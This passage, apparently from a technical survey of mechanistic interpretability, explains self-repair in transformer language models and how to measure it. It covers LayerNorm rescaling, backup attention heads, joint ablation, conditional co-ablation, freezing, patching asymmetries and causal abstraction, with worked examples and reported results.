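LayerNorm divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length. Let *S* be this factor in the intact model, *S′* the factor after the ablation, and *L* the logit of the right token. If nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda's derivation gives

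TE = (S/S′) · DE − (S/S′ − 1) · L

and subtracting this from the direct effect leaves

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) · (L − DE)

Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. Suppose the other components add up to a vector of length 49, and the head adds a vector of length 1 in the same direction, for a total length of 50. Without the head, the length is 49, so *S/S′* is 50/49, or about 1.02. Replacing the head's output with a vector of length 1 at a right angle to the rest barely changes this ratio, because the new length is √(49² + 1²), or about 49.01.

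Suppose the logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. Without rescaling, ablating the head would lower the logit to 9.5. But LayerNorm now divides by a smaller number, which multiplies the result by 1.02 and gives 9.69. The total effect is therefore 0.31 and the self-repair is 0.19, or 38% of the direct effect, all of it from LayerNorm's rescaling rather than from later components.

Rushing and Nanda checked the direction of this change on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. Among the 2% of tokens with the highest direct effect, *S* was larger than *S′* for 90.66% with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another last-layer head could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. The three methods don't always differ this much. For one head in GPT-2 Small, they changed the factor by similar amounts.

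Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The ratio of repair to direct effect can take extreme values on individual tokens, so they counted anything below 0% as 0% and anything above 100% as 100%. An average of 30% could mean that the rescaling restores 30% on every token, or that it restores all of the effect or more on three tokens in ten and nothing on the other seven. They point out the second possibility and treat the number as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate. In places they also describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

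Later studies attribute smaller shares to rescaling. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to it. Their task was judging statements as true or false, and they measured a difference between logits. This choice of measure probably explains part of why their figure is lower. *L* in the formula is then the logit difference, which is often much smaller than the logit of a confident prediction. With the same factor of 1.02, a difference of 3 between two answers gives a repair of at most about 0.06. Rescaling also multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks first.

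Whether this counts as self-repair, and how much, depends on how a researcher defines the direct effect. The definition used so far keeps the rescaling factor at its intact value. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) instead recomputes the factor after removing the component, which would make the direct effect in the example 0.31 and the self-repair zero. For the heads of GPT-2 Small, the paper reports that direct effects estimated with the intact factor differ from those estimated with the recomputed factor by about 49% on average.

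### Neurons that stop subtracting

Rushing and Nanda also looked inside the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They ablated a head just before it and selected the 2% of tokens on which the MLP repaired the most. For each token, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. In most cases, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, which is anti-erasure. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only the layer's output would have missed the erasure.

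A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that contributed most to the repair restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The top neuron differed between prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, even the neuron most often among the top ten contributors was there on only 16% of tokens.

No reliable figure exists for the share of self-repair that comes from these neurons. Rushing and Nanda considered calculating one but found that small changes to the experiment could alter it a lot. The top neurons' contributions can add up to more than the layer's entire repair, because many other neurons change in the opposite direction. By their estimate, about 60% of the neurons in the layer hardly respond, and the other 40% make small changes that largely cancel out. Choosing the largest positive change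 among thousands of neurons also partly guarantees a large value. Not all of the neurons that contribute most to repair do so by erasing, and in Llama-7B only the first-ranked neuron did so on average.

### Different sources in different models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, avoid the problem of unstable percentages by accounting for the repair in logits. They returned to indirect object identification and studied six Pythia models of different sizes. In each, they zeroed or weakened the heads that retrieve the right name until the heads' direct contribution had fallen by roughly 0.8 logits. They then divided the response into four parts. One is the change in two copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have retrieved. The others are the changes in all other heads, in the MLPs and in the final rescaling. The table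 gives average logits over 2,000 new prompts for four of the models:

| | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.888 | 0.851 |
| Restored by weaker suppression | 0.583 | −0.045 | 0.167 | 0.076 |
| Restored by other heads | 0.171 | 1.106 | 0.093 | 0.071 |
| Restored by MLPs | −0.010 | −0.085 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| Restored by rescaling | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.049 |
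| Total effect | −0.067 | −0.226 | 0.476 | 0.581 |

The two smaller models overcorrected on average, so the total effect would make the retrieval heads look slightly harmful. In the 410M model, most of the repair came from the suppression heads, which had less to suppress. In the 1B model, most of it came from other heads, and a single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive responses. The 12B model restored only about a third of the loss.

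Gupta and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In the intact 410M model, the suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1, a quarter of its final value, so it can recover a lot when those heads suppress less. In the 12B model they lower it by only 0.2. The results don't establish that large models repair less in general, because the trend across sizes isn't smooth, the study includes only one trained model of each size, and all the prompts follow a few templates. But they do show that researchers can't carry over a correction for self-repair from one model to another.

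Self-repair also occurs under milder damage than ablation. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads kept working but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the output fell by only 0.54. This suggests that self-repair isn't just a reaction to unnatural replacement values, though the rounding was deliberately crude and doesn't test practical compression. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in image models by comparing ablations with random changes of equal size. The compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

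### Why models would repair themselves

A model never loses a head in normal use, so it's unclear why training would produce backups. Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain this with the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a running prediction of the next token and many layers each reduce its remaining error. Several heads in different layers may then be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. Once one of them has done it, its output would keep later heads from repeating it. If a researcher ablates that head, a later head would do the job instead, even though no part of the model exists for the purpose of repair.

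Part of the evidence is that predictions tend to build up gradually. When researchers apply the unembedding to the residual stream at intermediate layers, they often see the right token emerge over several layers, with many components contributing.

Rushing and Nanda also tested whether heads respond to their own output. They added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads, then ran the model again. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, and the reduction grew when they added three or five copies of the output. This would be expected if the output acts as a signal that the task is already done. But other heads contributed more, and some contributed more in some cases and less in others. Adding several copies of a head's output may also put the model in a state it never reaches on its own.

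Their most direct evidence comes from the name movers. On more general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also copy names in the original task when given the residual stream that the earlier name movers read. Both results suggest the two groups respond to the same signal, and that the backups normally receive it after the name movers have already copied the name. However, giving a later head an earlier stream amounts to zeroing every component in between, so the test removes more than the name movers' output.

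Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. Some steps in the name circuit seem too specialised for many layers to perform, such as the one that stops the name movers from attending to the repeated name. They had also noticed informally that induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, don't seem to have backups. But *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' gain on repeated random text, with the smallest loss in GPT-2 Large. Other heads can clearly sustain the ability in some models. These figures are total effects, though, so we can't tell from them whether the other heads took over after the ablation or were already producing most of the gain.

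The hypothesis doesn't explain the rescaling, which follows from the arithmetic of LayerNorm. It also isn't needed to explain anti-erasure, where a later component has less to oppose. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that what looks like self-repair generally comes from counterweights, components that already oppose the signal in the intact model.

### How to measure it

To measure self-repair, a researcher computes the direct and total effects on the same prompts and with the same replacement value.

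1. Run the intact model on each prompt. Record the component's output at the position where the model predicts the answer, the contribution of every later component, and the final rescaling factor.
2. Calculate the direct effect as (*c* − *c̃*) · *w* / *σ*, as in the first section. If the outcome is a logit difference, *w* is the difference between the two tokens' unembedding directions.
3. Ablate the component at that same position, let everything after it respond, and record the total effect. With resample ablation, average over several replacements, as McGrath and colleagues did.
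4. Plot one point per prompt, with the direct effect on the horizontal axis and the total effect on the vertical axis.
5. For points with a large gap between the two effects, compare the later components' contributions before and after the ablation. Whatever they leave unexplained is due to the rescaling.

If there is no net repair, the points lie on the diagonal, where the two effects are equal. If the repair is complete, they lie on the horizontal axis. Points between the two indicate partial repair, and points below the axis indicate overcorrection when the direct effect is positive. (Rushing and Nanda plot the change in the logit instead of the total effect, so their graphs are upside down by comparison.) The table shows how one might read the averages for five invented heads:

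| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | Important, with little net repair |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | Later components hide most of its direct effect |
| 1.2 | −0.3 | Later components overcorrect |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Little effect on these prompts |
| 0.0 | 1.1 | Works through later components |

An ordinary ablation test would miss the head with effects of 1.2 and 0.1. Before calling its importance masked, a researcher should check the later components in the intact run. If they contributed little in that run but a lot after the ablation, the model relied on the head and had a backup. If they were already subtracting about 1.1 in response to the head, the head contributed little on balance.

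Averaging repaired shares across prompts requires the same care as in Rushing and Nanda's estimate for LayerNorm. Suppose one prompt has a direct effect of 2.0 and a self-repair of 1.0, and another has a direct effect of 0.01 and a self-repair of 0.10. The repaired shares are 50% and 1,000%, which average 525%. Dividing the total repair by the total direct effect gives 1.10/2.01, or 55%, which describes the repair much better. Gupta and colleagues calculate their shares this way. The plot is still worth keeping, because an overall repair of 55% may include prompts with no repair and prompts with overcorrection.

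Rushing and Nanda suggest keeping the LayerNorm factor at its value from the unablated run if rescaling accounts for a large part of the repair. They also advise against zero ablation, which tends to change the length of the residual stream the most.

### Where the method fails

The formula compares the total effect with the direct effect, so it works best for components that affect the logit directly. Early components often only supply information to later ones. Suppose an early head has no direct effect, but later components use its information to add 2.0 to the logit. When a researcher ablates the head, another early head supplies most of the same information, and the logit falls by only 0.5. The second head has made up for 1.5 of the 2.0 logits, but the formula gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which looks like slight downstream breakage. The same problem applies to any component at an earlier token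 position.

Even for a late head, the formula gives only a net figure. If a head adds 1.0 directly and helps another head add 0.6, and a backup restores 0.6 after the ablation, the total effect is 1.0. This equals the direct effect, so the formula gives a repair of zero.

Measuring direct effects can also miss the components that do the repairing. Ahmad and colleagues point out that projecting a component's output onto the unembedding becomes less informative further from the final layer, and they think this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. Rushing and Nanda also call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation of their study. A small gap between direct and total effect therefore doesn't rule out backups for an early component. To look for them, a researcher also has to intervene on the suspected backups, as methods such as *Conditional Co-Ablation*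 (2026) do.

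## Uncovering hidden backups by joint ablation and by freezing later layers

When ablating a component changes little, either the component is unimportant or something else has made up for its loss. To find out which, a researcher can prevent the suspected backup from compensating. Joint ablation removes both components. Freezing holds the backup's output at its value from the intact run, so it can't respond to the loss. Unlike the comparison of direct and total effects, both methods also work for early components that affect the output only through later ones.

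### The interaction of two components

Suppose ablating component A lowers the logit difference by 0.1, ablating B leaves it unchanged, and ablating both lowers it by 1.2. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

interaction(A, B) = TE(A, B) − TE(A) − TE(B) = 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.0 = 1.1

If the two components worked independently, the joint effect would be 0.1. The interaction also equals the increase in the effect of ablating one component once the other is ablated. Ablating B has no effect in the intact model but an effect of 1.1 after A is ablated. Because the formula is symmetric, it doesn't distinguish the backup from the component it backs up. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check which one contributes to the answer in the intact run.

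The interaction depends on the outcome measure. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one, which is 4 in the intact model, and nothing responds to an ablation. On the logit scale, the single effects are 2 and 2, the joint effect is 4, and the interaction is zero. But the probability of the right answer falls from 0.98 to 0.88 when one head is missing and to 0.50 when both are. On this scale, the single effects are 0.10 each and the joint effect is 0.48, so the interaction is 0.28 even though neither head compensates for the other. Accuracy distorts the interaction even more, because the answer changes only when the logit difference crosses zero.

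### OR and AND

In an OR arrangement, either of two components can produce the full signal alone. In an AND arrangement, both are needed, for instance because one head finds a piece of information and the next one uses it. In the table, the full signal is worth 1.2 logits, and a third case has each component supplying half. "Restore" means giving one component its original value back in a run where both have lost their information.

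| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Restore A only | Restore B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | +1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| AND | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Removing one component at a time misses both members of an OR pair, because the other member is still there, while restoring one at a time misses both members of an AND pair, because the other is still absent. Heimersheim and Nanda explained the difference between the two procedures this way. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that standard circuit-finding methods can leave out OR-like paths, and combined removal with restoration to recover them.

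Ablation tests the effect of removing a component, so it may show no effect when components are in an OR arrangement, where any one of them is enough to produce the behavior. A restoration test takes only one more scan of the components. If removing a component has no effect but restoring it has a large one, that component is a good candidate for joint ablation.

### What a patching effect contains

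Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put the difference between removal and restoration into a formula. Let *x* be the original prompt and *x′* a corrupted version of it. The two effects of a component *C* are

removal = Y(x) − Y(x | do(C = c(x′)))

restoration = Y(x′ | do(C = c(x))) − Y(x′)

Removal and restoration change the component by the same amount, but the rest of the model is processing *x* during removal and *x′* during restoration. If the component's contribution depends on what the rest of the model is doing, the two effects differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the removal effect equals the restoration effect plus an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. A transformer always has a bypass because the residual stream carries earlier information around every component.

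This interaction has the opposite sign to the one from joint ablation. In the OR row of the table, removing A has an effect of 0 and restoring it has an effect of 1.2, so removal minus restoration is −1.2. In the AND row, the difference is +1.2. To avoid confusion, "the gap" below means the effect of removal minus the effect of restoration.

The gap has an upper limit:

|gap| ≤ ‖Δc‖ · ‖Δr‖ · K

Here *Δc* is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, *Δr* is the change in the rest of the stream at that point, and *K* is the greatest curvature of the function that later layers compute from the stream. If later layers respond linearly, *K* is zero and removal and restoration agree.

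The effects of restoring a head and removing it often disagree in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts from indirect object identification, the task with two names. The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names. The rank correlation between the two effects was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15. Restoring one name mover raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head, but removing it lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Four backup heads dropped from ranks 4–12 under restoration to ranks 15–128 under removal.

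Ranking heads by restoration instead of removal misses a different set. Nine heads in the published circuit detect a repeated name or pass on information needed to detect it. All nine ranked in the top 26 under removal, but only one did under restoration, where their ranks ranged from 19 to 139. Their output is useful only if later heads are also processing a prompt with a repeated name, and the corrupted prompt doesn't have one.

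Making the two prompts more similar shrinks the gap, as the formula predicts. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, the rank correlation rose to 0.919. But both prompts then contained a repeated name, so the test no longer removed the information that a name was repeated. All four of the circuit's induction heads fell out of the top 26 in the removal ranking, including one that had ranked second when the corrupted prompt used unrelated names.

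Testing whole groups doesn't remove the problem either. The effect of ablating a group is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more members, and a group of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full combinatorial search is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and suggest reporting the gap as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. They also warn against relying on good results from artificial models. The gap was practically zero in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, so a method can do well on such models without being tested on this problem.

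### Conditional co-ablation

If a researcher already knows the main components for a task, there is no need to try every pair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the known components first and then looks for components that have become more important. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a primary set *S*, such as the three name movers in GPT-2 small.
2. In the intact model, zero each of the other components alone and record how much the output changes.
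3. Zero *S* and keep it that way. Then zero each of the other components in turn and record how much the output changes again.
4. Subtract the change in step 2 from the change in step 3, and rank the components by the result.
5. Test the top candidates with a separate intervention on new prompts.

The size of a change is the variance of the shifts in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts and positions:

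E(u | S) = average of Var_p( z_S − z_S∪u )

score(u) = E(u | S) − E(u | nothing ablated)

*z_S* are the logits with *S* ablated, and *z_S∪u* are the logits with component *u* ablated as well. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the variance nor the probabilities. For small changes in the logits, the variance is about twice the KL divergence between the two outputs. The score doesn't use the right answer, so the method needs no labels.

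Suppose a backup has a value of 0.02 in the intact model and 0.60 after *S* is removed, while an unrelated but important head has a value of 0.50 in both cases. Their scores are 0.58 and 0, although the unrelated head does far more in the intact model. A score that measures only a component's effect or activity in the intact model could not distinguish a fully dormant backup from an inert component, since both would score zero.

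The test case was again the names task in GPT-2 small, the only circuit with documented backup heads. The score ranked the eight known backups above other heads with an ROC-AUC of 0.941 (0.5 is chance). Among competing scores that measure a head's effect in the intact model, the best reached 0.665. An earlier version of the paper gave 0.91 and 0.82, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Eight heads from a single circuit are also a small sample. A simple observational score, based on which heads are active together with the name movers, did nearly as well, at 0.93.

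The researchers then tested whether the eight highest-scoring heads complete the circuit. If the circuit is complete, ablating the name movers should change the margin between the two names by the same amount in the circuit alone as in the full model. The first column below gives the difference between these two changes. The next two compare the effect of ablating the name movers and the chosen heads in the full model with the effect of ablating the name movers and the documented backups. The last column gives the damage to predictions on unrelated text. Lower is better in every column.

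| Heads added to the name movers | Difference in response | Distance in margin | Distance in output (KL) | Change on unrelated text (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.300 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.236 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Top eight by effect after ablating the name movers | 0.181 | 1.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Random heads | 0.499 | 1.24 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

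Without any added heads, the difference in response was 0.474, so conditional co-ablation halved it. Choosing heads only because they matter once the name movers are gone reduced it further, but ablating those heads hurt performance on unrelated text much more and had quite a different effect on the task. The subtraction in step 4 is meant to exclude heads that were important all along.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the selected heads as closely matching the documented backups, which the output distributions support more strongly than the margins do. The distance in margin, 0.99, is large compared with the intact margin of about 2.6, and random heads were not much worse at 1.24.

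Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that three of the four documented backups that behave much like name movers had about the same effect on the logit difference whether or not the name movers were present, so they look more like steady contributors than dormant replacements. Other backups did change when the name movers were ablated. One head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. For these measurements, they ablated heads using values from corrupted prompts and measured only the logits of the two names, while conditional co-ablation uses zeros and covers the whole output. The same head may therefore count as a backup under one procedure and not the other.

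The method also depends on a good choice of *S*. In the earlier version of the paper, it reached an ROC-AUC of only 0.60 when used to find the primary heads, so it is suited to completing a known circuit rather than discovering one.

### Freezing a suspected backup

Joint ablation removes everything the backup does, including what it already did in the intact model, while freezing removes only its response to the other component's ablation. The table extends the three-component example from the first section, assuming that B and C respond to A but not to each other.

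| | A | B | C | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| A ablated | 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| A ablated, B frozen | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B ablated | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B ablated | 3.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Freezing B removes a further 1.5 logits, which is exactly B's response. The interaction from joint ablation is also 3.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.5. The two methods give the same result here because the components' contributions add up. In a real model the results can differ, because C might respond to the change in B.

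*Conditional Co-Ablation* used freezing as an independent check. Ablating GPT-2 small's name movers raised the direct contribution of the documented backups from 0.57 to 1.68, and the margin between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the margin by another 0.57. That is only about half the rise in their direct contribution, which suggests other parts of the model compensated in turn.

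Freezing the eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation caused a drop of 0.90. Freezing the heads with the largest effects after the ablation caused a drop of only 0.03, so those heads were important but had not changed their behavior in a way that helped. Freezing eight random heads caused a drop of 0.27, with a spread of 0.37 across four sets of prompts.

The researchers also used freezing to measure repair for several groups of heads with no documented backups, including heads that continue repeated sequences. They compared the repair carried by each remaining head with its co-ablation score on other prompts. The two agreed in direction in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank agreement was only 0.123. A high score is therefore a reason to test whether a component carries out repair, but is not yet evidence that it does.

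Freezing every later component at once gives the direct effect. Freezing them one at a time, or one type at a time, shows where the repair comes from. The amounts of repair lost in these separate tests may not add up to the total, because the components left unfrozen can respond when others are frozen.

### The mixture that freezing creates

A frozen component keeps the output it had in the intact model, but the residual stream around it no longer contains the ablated signal. This combination might never occur on a natural input.

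The problem is clearest with erasure. In the earlier example, one head adds 1.0 to the logit and a later head subtracts 0.7 in response, so ordinary ablation of the early head lowers the logit by 0.3. If the researcher freezes the later head, it still subtracts 0.7 after the early head's signal is gone, and the logit falls by 1.0. That is the early head's direct effect, but the two heads together contributed only 0.3 to the intact model's logit. Any layers after the frozen head also receive the −0.7 without the 1.0 that normally offsets it, which may activate a dormant pathway.

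A researcher should run the same checks for unnatural activations on the frozen model as on the ablated one. As a control, the researcher can freeze the suspected backup without ablating anything. If this changes the output at all, the code has a bug. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type after the ablation shows how much of the loss comes from preventing any response at all.

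### Freezing the normalisation

A researcher can also freeze the LayerNorm factor, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, to separate repair by later components from automatic rescaling. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, holding the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model raised the ROC-AUC for identifying the documented backups from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups' effects still grew by about 80% as much as before, while the other heads' effects shrank on average. Rescaling had therefore added background noise but had not produced the main result.

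The frozen normalisation factor no longer matches the residual stream it divides, so the normalised vector has an unusual length. After the last layer, this only rescales the logits. Earlier in the model, the vector is the input to attention heads and MLPs, and its length may be one that did not occur in training.

Some components also work through the normalisation, and freezing it hides what they do. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons that have large output weights but write mostly along directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so they have little direct effect on the logits. Instead, they increase the norm of the residual stream. LayerNorm then divides the stream by a larger number, which shrinks all the differences between logits. This makes the model less confident without changing which word it ranks highest.

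If a neuron adds a vector of length 30 to a stream of length 40, at a right angle to the stream and to every unembedding direction, the total length is √(40² + 30²) = 50. If the top answer leads the next one by 4 logits, ablating the neuron raises the lead to 4 × 50/40 = 5. The total effect is 4 − 5 = −1, and the odds between the two answers change by a factor of about 2.7. The direct effect is zero, and the ablation has no effect when the normalisation is frozen.

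A researcher would dismiss this neuron if they looked only at direct effects, froze the normalisation factor to get a cleaner measurement, or counted only changes in the top answer. For a claim about how confidently a model states falsehoods, the normalisation factor has to be allowed to vary in at least one version of the test.

### Conflict between an image and prior knowledge

Two studies have used joint ablation to study hallucination in models that process images and text. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour a strawberry usually is, many models answered "blue" instead of "red". The researchers kept the cases where a model correctly answered both this question and one about the picture itself. They then looked for attention heads that the remembered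 answer depends on, and zeroed them at the last token of the prompt.

| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Remembered answers flipped by zeroing the group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Remembered answers flipped by the most effective single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of group flips that no single head could produce | 85.5% | 35.3% |
| Answers about the picture flipped by zeroing the group | 2.4% | 0.8% |

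Ablating one head at a time in Qwen-VL 7B caused flips in fewer than one case in ten, so someone who ran only that test might have concluded that no head mattered much. In PaliGemma 3B, a single head accounted for about 60% of the group's effect. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that redundancy differs between architectures.

However, a flip rate can't show whether heads back each other up or their effects simply add. Suppose the remembered answer has a margin of 2.5 logits and five heads each add 0.6 to it. Removing one head leaves a margin of 1.9. Removing all five leaves −0.5 and flips the answer, even without any backup. Single ablations in the study did lower the margin, by 0.2 to 1.7, so the heads' effects were not fully hidden. Establishing redundancy would require comparing the group's effect on the margin with the sum of the single effects.

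The low flip rate on questions about the picture is evidence against general damage. But answering from the picture may just be easier to preserve, so this isn't a full control. The nearest thing to a comparison group is a set of heads that seemed to work against the patched answer. Zeroing eight of these in Qwen-VL 7B flipped 0.5% of remembered answers, but that is fewer heads than the original 21.

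### Heads with opposite effects

Joint ablation can also hide effects. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* studied questions that wrongly assume an object is in the image. The researchers ran the model on such a question, replacing each head's value with its value from a neutral question about the same image. They classified a head as driving hallucination if the replacement weakened the model's preference for the false answer, and as resisting hallucination if it strengthened that preference.

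Zeroing the two groups separately had opposite effects in all five models, as mentioned in the first section. On the full set of object questions, zeroing the driving heads cut the hallucination rate from 44.4% to 22.4% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the researchers zeroed equal numbers of both kinds, the rate was between the two results, and often close to the baseline or above it. A researcher who tested only this mixed group might have concluded that none of the heads affected hallucination.

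This needn't involve any interaction. Summed over all heads, the driving scores averaged 1.51 times the resisting scores, but the resisting scores were more concentrated. The top five resisting heads held 27.2% of the resisting total, and the top five driving heads held 14.0% of the driving total. On these averages, the top five driving heads add up to 21.1% of the resisting total (1.51 × 14.0%), less than the top five resisting heads. Removing equal numbers of each could therefore easily leave hallucination unchanged or raise it, so it helps to sort a group's members by the sign of their individual effects before ablating them together.

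### The cost of searching

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B form about 61 billion pairs. Conditional co-ablation needs roughly two scans of the components for each primary set. For GPT-2 small's heads, with three name movers as the primary set, that is fewer than 300 ablations per batch of prompts. Restoration effects, or a list of components active at the same time, can narrow the search further.

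A search over pairs can still fail if a component has more than one backup. Suppose any one of A, B and C is enough to produce a signal of 1.2. Ablating one or two of them has no effect, so all three pairwise interactions are zero. Only ablating all three reduces the signal by 1.2. Conditional co-ablation starting from A would also find nothing, because B or C alone can still produce the signal. It would find C if the primary set contained both A and B. When several components appear to do the same thing, it is better to begin by ablating all of them, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers, and then restore them one at a time.

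### When the joint ablation breaks the model

Removing more components moves the model further from the states it reaches on natural inputs. Damage may also build up without visible effect until the output suddenly fails. Two unrelated components can then show a large positive interaction because removing both does enough damage to make the output fail, while removing either one alone does not.

Ablating more heads can even have a smaller effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the names circuit in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, because those heads supported the right name, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because they then favoured the wrong name. The larger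 ablation lowered the logit difference less than the smaller one on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts.

A joint ablation therefore needs a matched control. To claim that B backs up A, a researcher should compare the interaction of A and B with the interactions of A and randomly chosen components of the same type and layer as B. Comparing only with the intact model isn't enough. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroing random heads along with the name movers changed predictions on unrelated text more than zeroing the documented backups did (a divergence of 0.24 compared with 0.09). A loss of performance on the names task after zeroing those random heads would therefore partly reflect general damage.

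## Stricter tests: interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An ablation can show that a model's behaviour depends on a component, but not what information the component carries. Suppose a model answers a question if a certain margin is positive and declines otherwise. Component A adds 2 to the margin if the model has learned about the person in the question, and subtracts 2 if it hasn't. Component B adds 2 if the question is easy and subtracts 2 if it is hard. The rest of the model always subtracts 1. For an easy question about a famous athlete, the margin is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Both components average zero over a balanced set of questions, so mean ablation of either one lowers the margin to 1, even though only A carries information about whether the model has learned about the person.

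To tell them apart, a researcher can give each component in turn the value it takes when the same question is about an unknown athlete. Replacing A's value changes it from 2 to −2, which lowers the margin to −1, and the model declines. B's value stays at 2 because the question is just as easy, so the model still answers. In an interchange intervention like this, the researcher sets a component to the value it takes on a chosen second input and checks whether the output changes as a stated hypothesis predicts.

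### Writing the hypothesis as a causal model

This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned the theory into a three-step procedure: writing the hypothesis as a small causal model, aligning its variables with parts of the network, and testing the alignment with interchange interventions.

Take the hypothesis that a variable *K*, "this entity is known", decides whether a language model answers a question or declines. As a causal model, it reads:

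K = 1 if the model knows the entity in the question, and 0 if it does not

output = "answers" if K = 1, and "declines" if K = 0

This is the high-level causal model, and the network is the low-level one. An alignment specifies where the network holds each variable. For example, *K* might correspond to a sparse-autoencoder feature at the last token of the entity's name, and the output to the network's reply, classified as an answer or a refusal.

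Let *x* be the base prompt, on which the researcher intervenes, and *x′* the source prompt, which supplies the new value. *H* is the output of the high-level model, *N* is the network's reply, and *C* is the component aligned with *K*. The hypothesis predicts that

H(x | do(K = K(x′))) = N(x | do(C = c(x′)))

If this holds for every pair of prompts, and a matching equation holds for every other inner variable, the causal model is an abstraction of the network.

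Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two digits and stores their sum at a certain location. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If the researcher replaces the activity at that location with the activity from (4, 5, 6), the causal model predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location carried only the first digit, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Ablating the location would probably disrupt the output in both cases.

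Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a more general definition. Let *τ* translate states of the network into states of the causal model, and let *ω* translate interventions on the network into interventions on the causal model. For every intervention *i* that *ω* covers, the two routes must lead to the same result:

τ(network after i) = causal model after ω(i)

In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of network variables. The groups don't overlap, and the causal model doesn't represent network variables outside them.

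This framework also covers ablation and the analysis of direct and indirect effects, but with simpler causal models. In the simplest mediation analysis, the causal model is a chain from the input through the component to the output. A component passes the test if it transmits the whole effect of a change in the input. The chain doesn't specify which variable the component transmits, so passing is not evidence that the component carries *K* in particular.

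### An early case study

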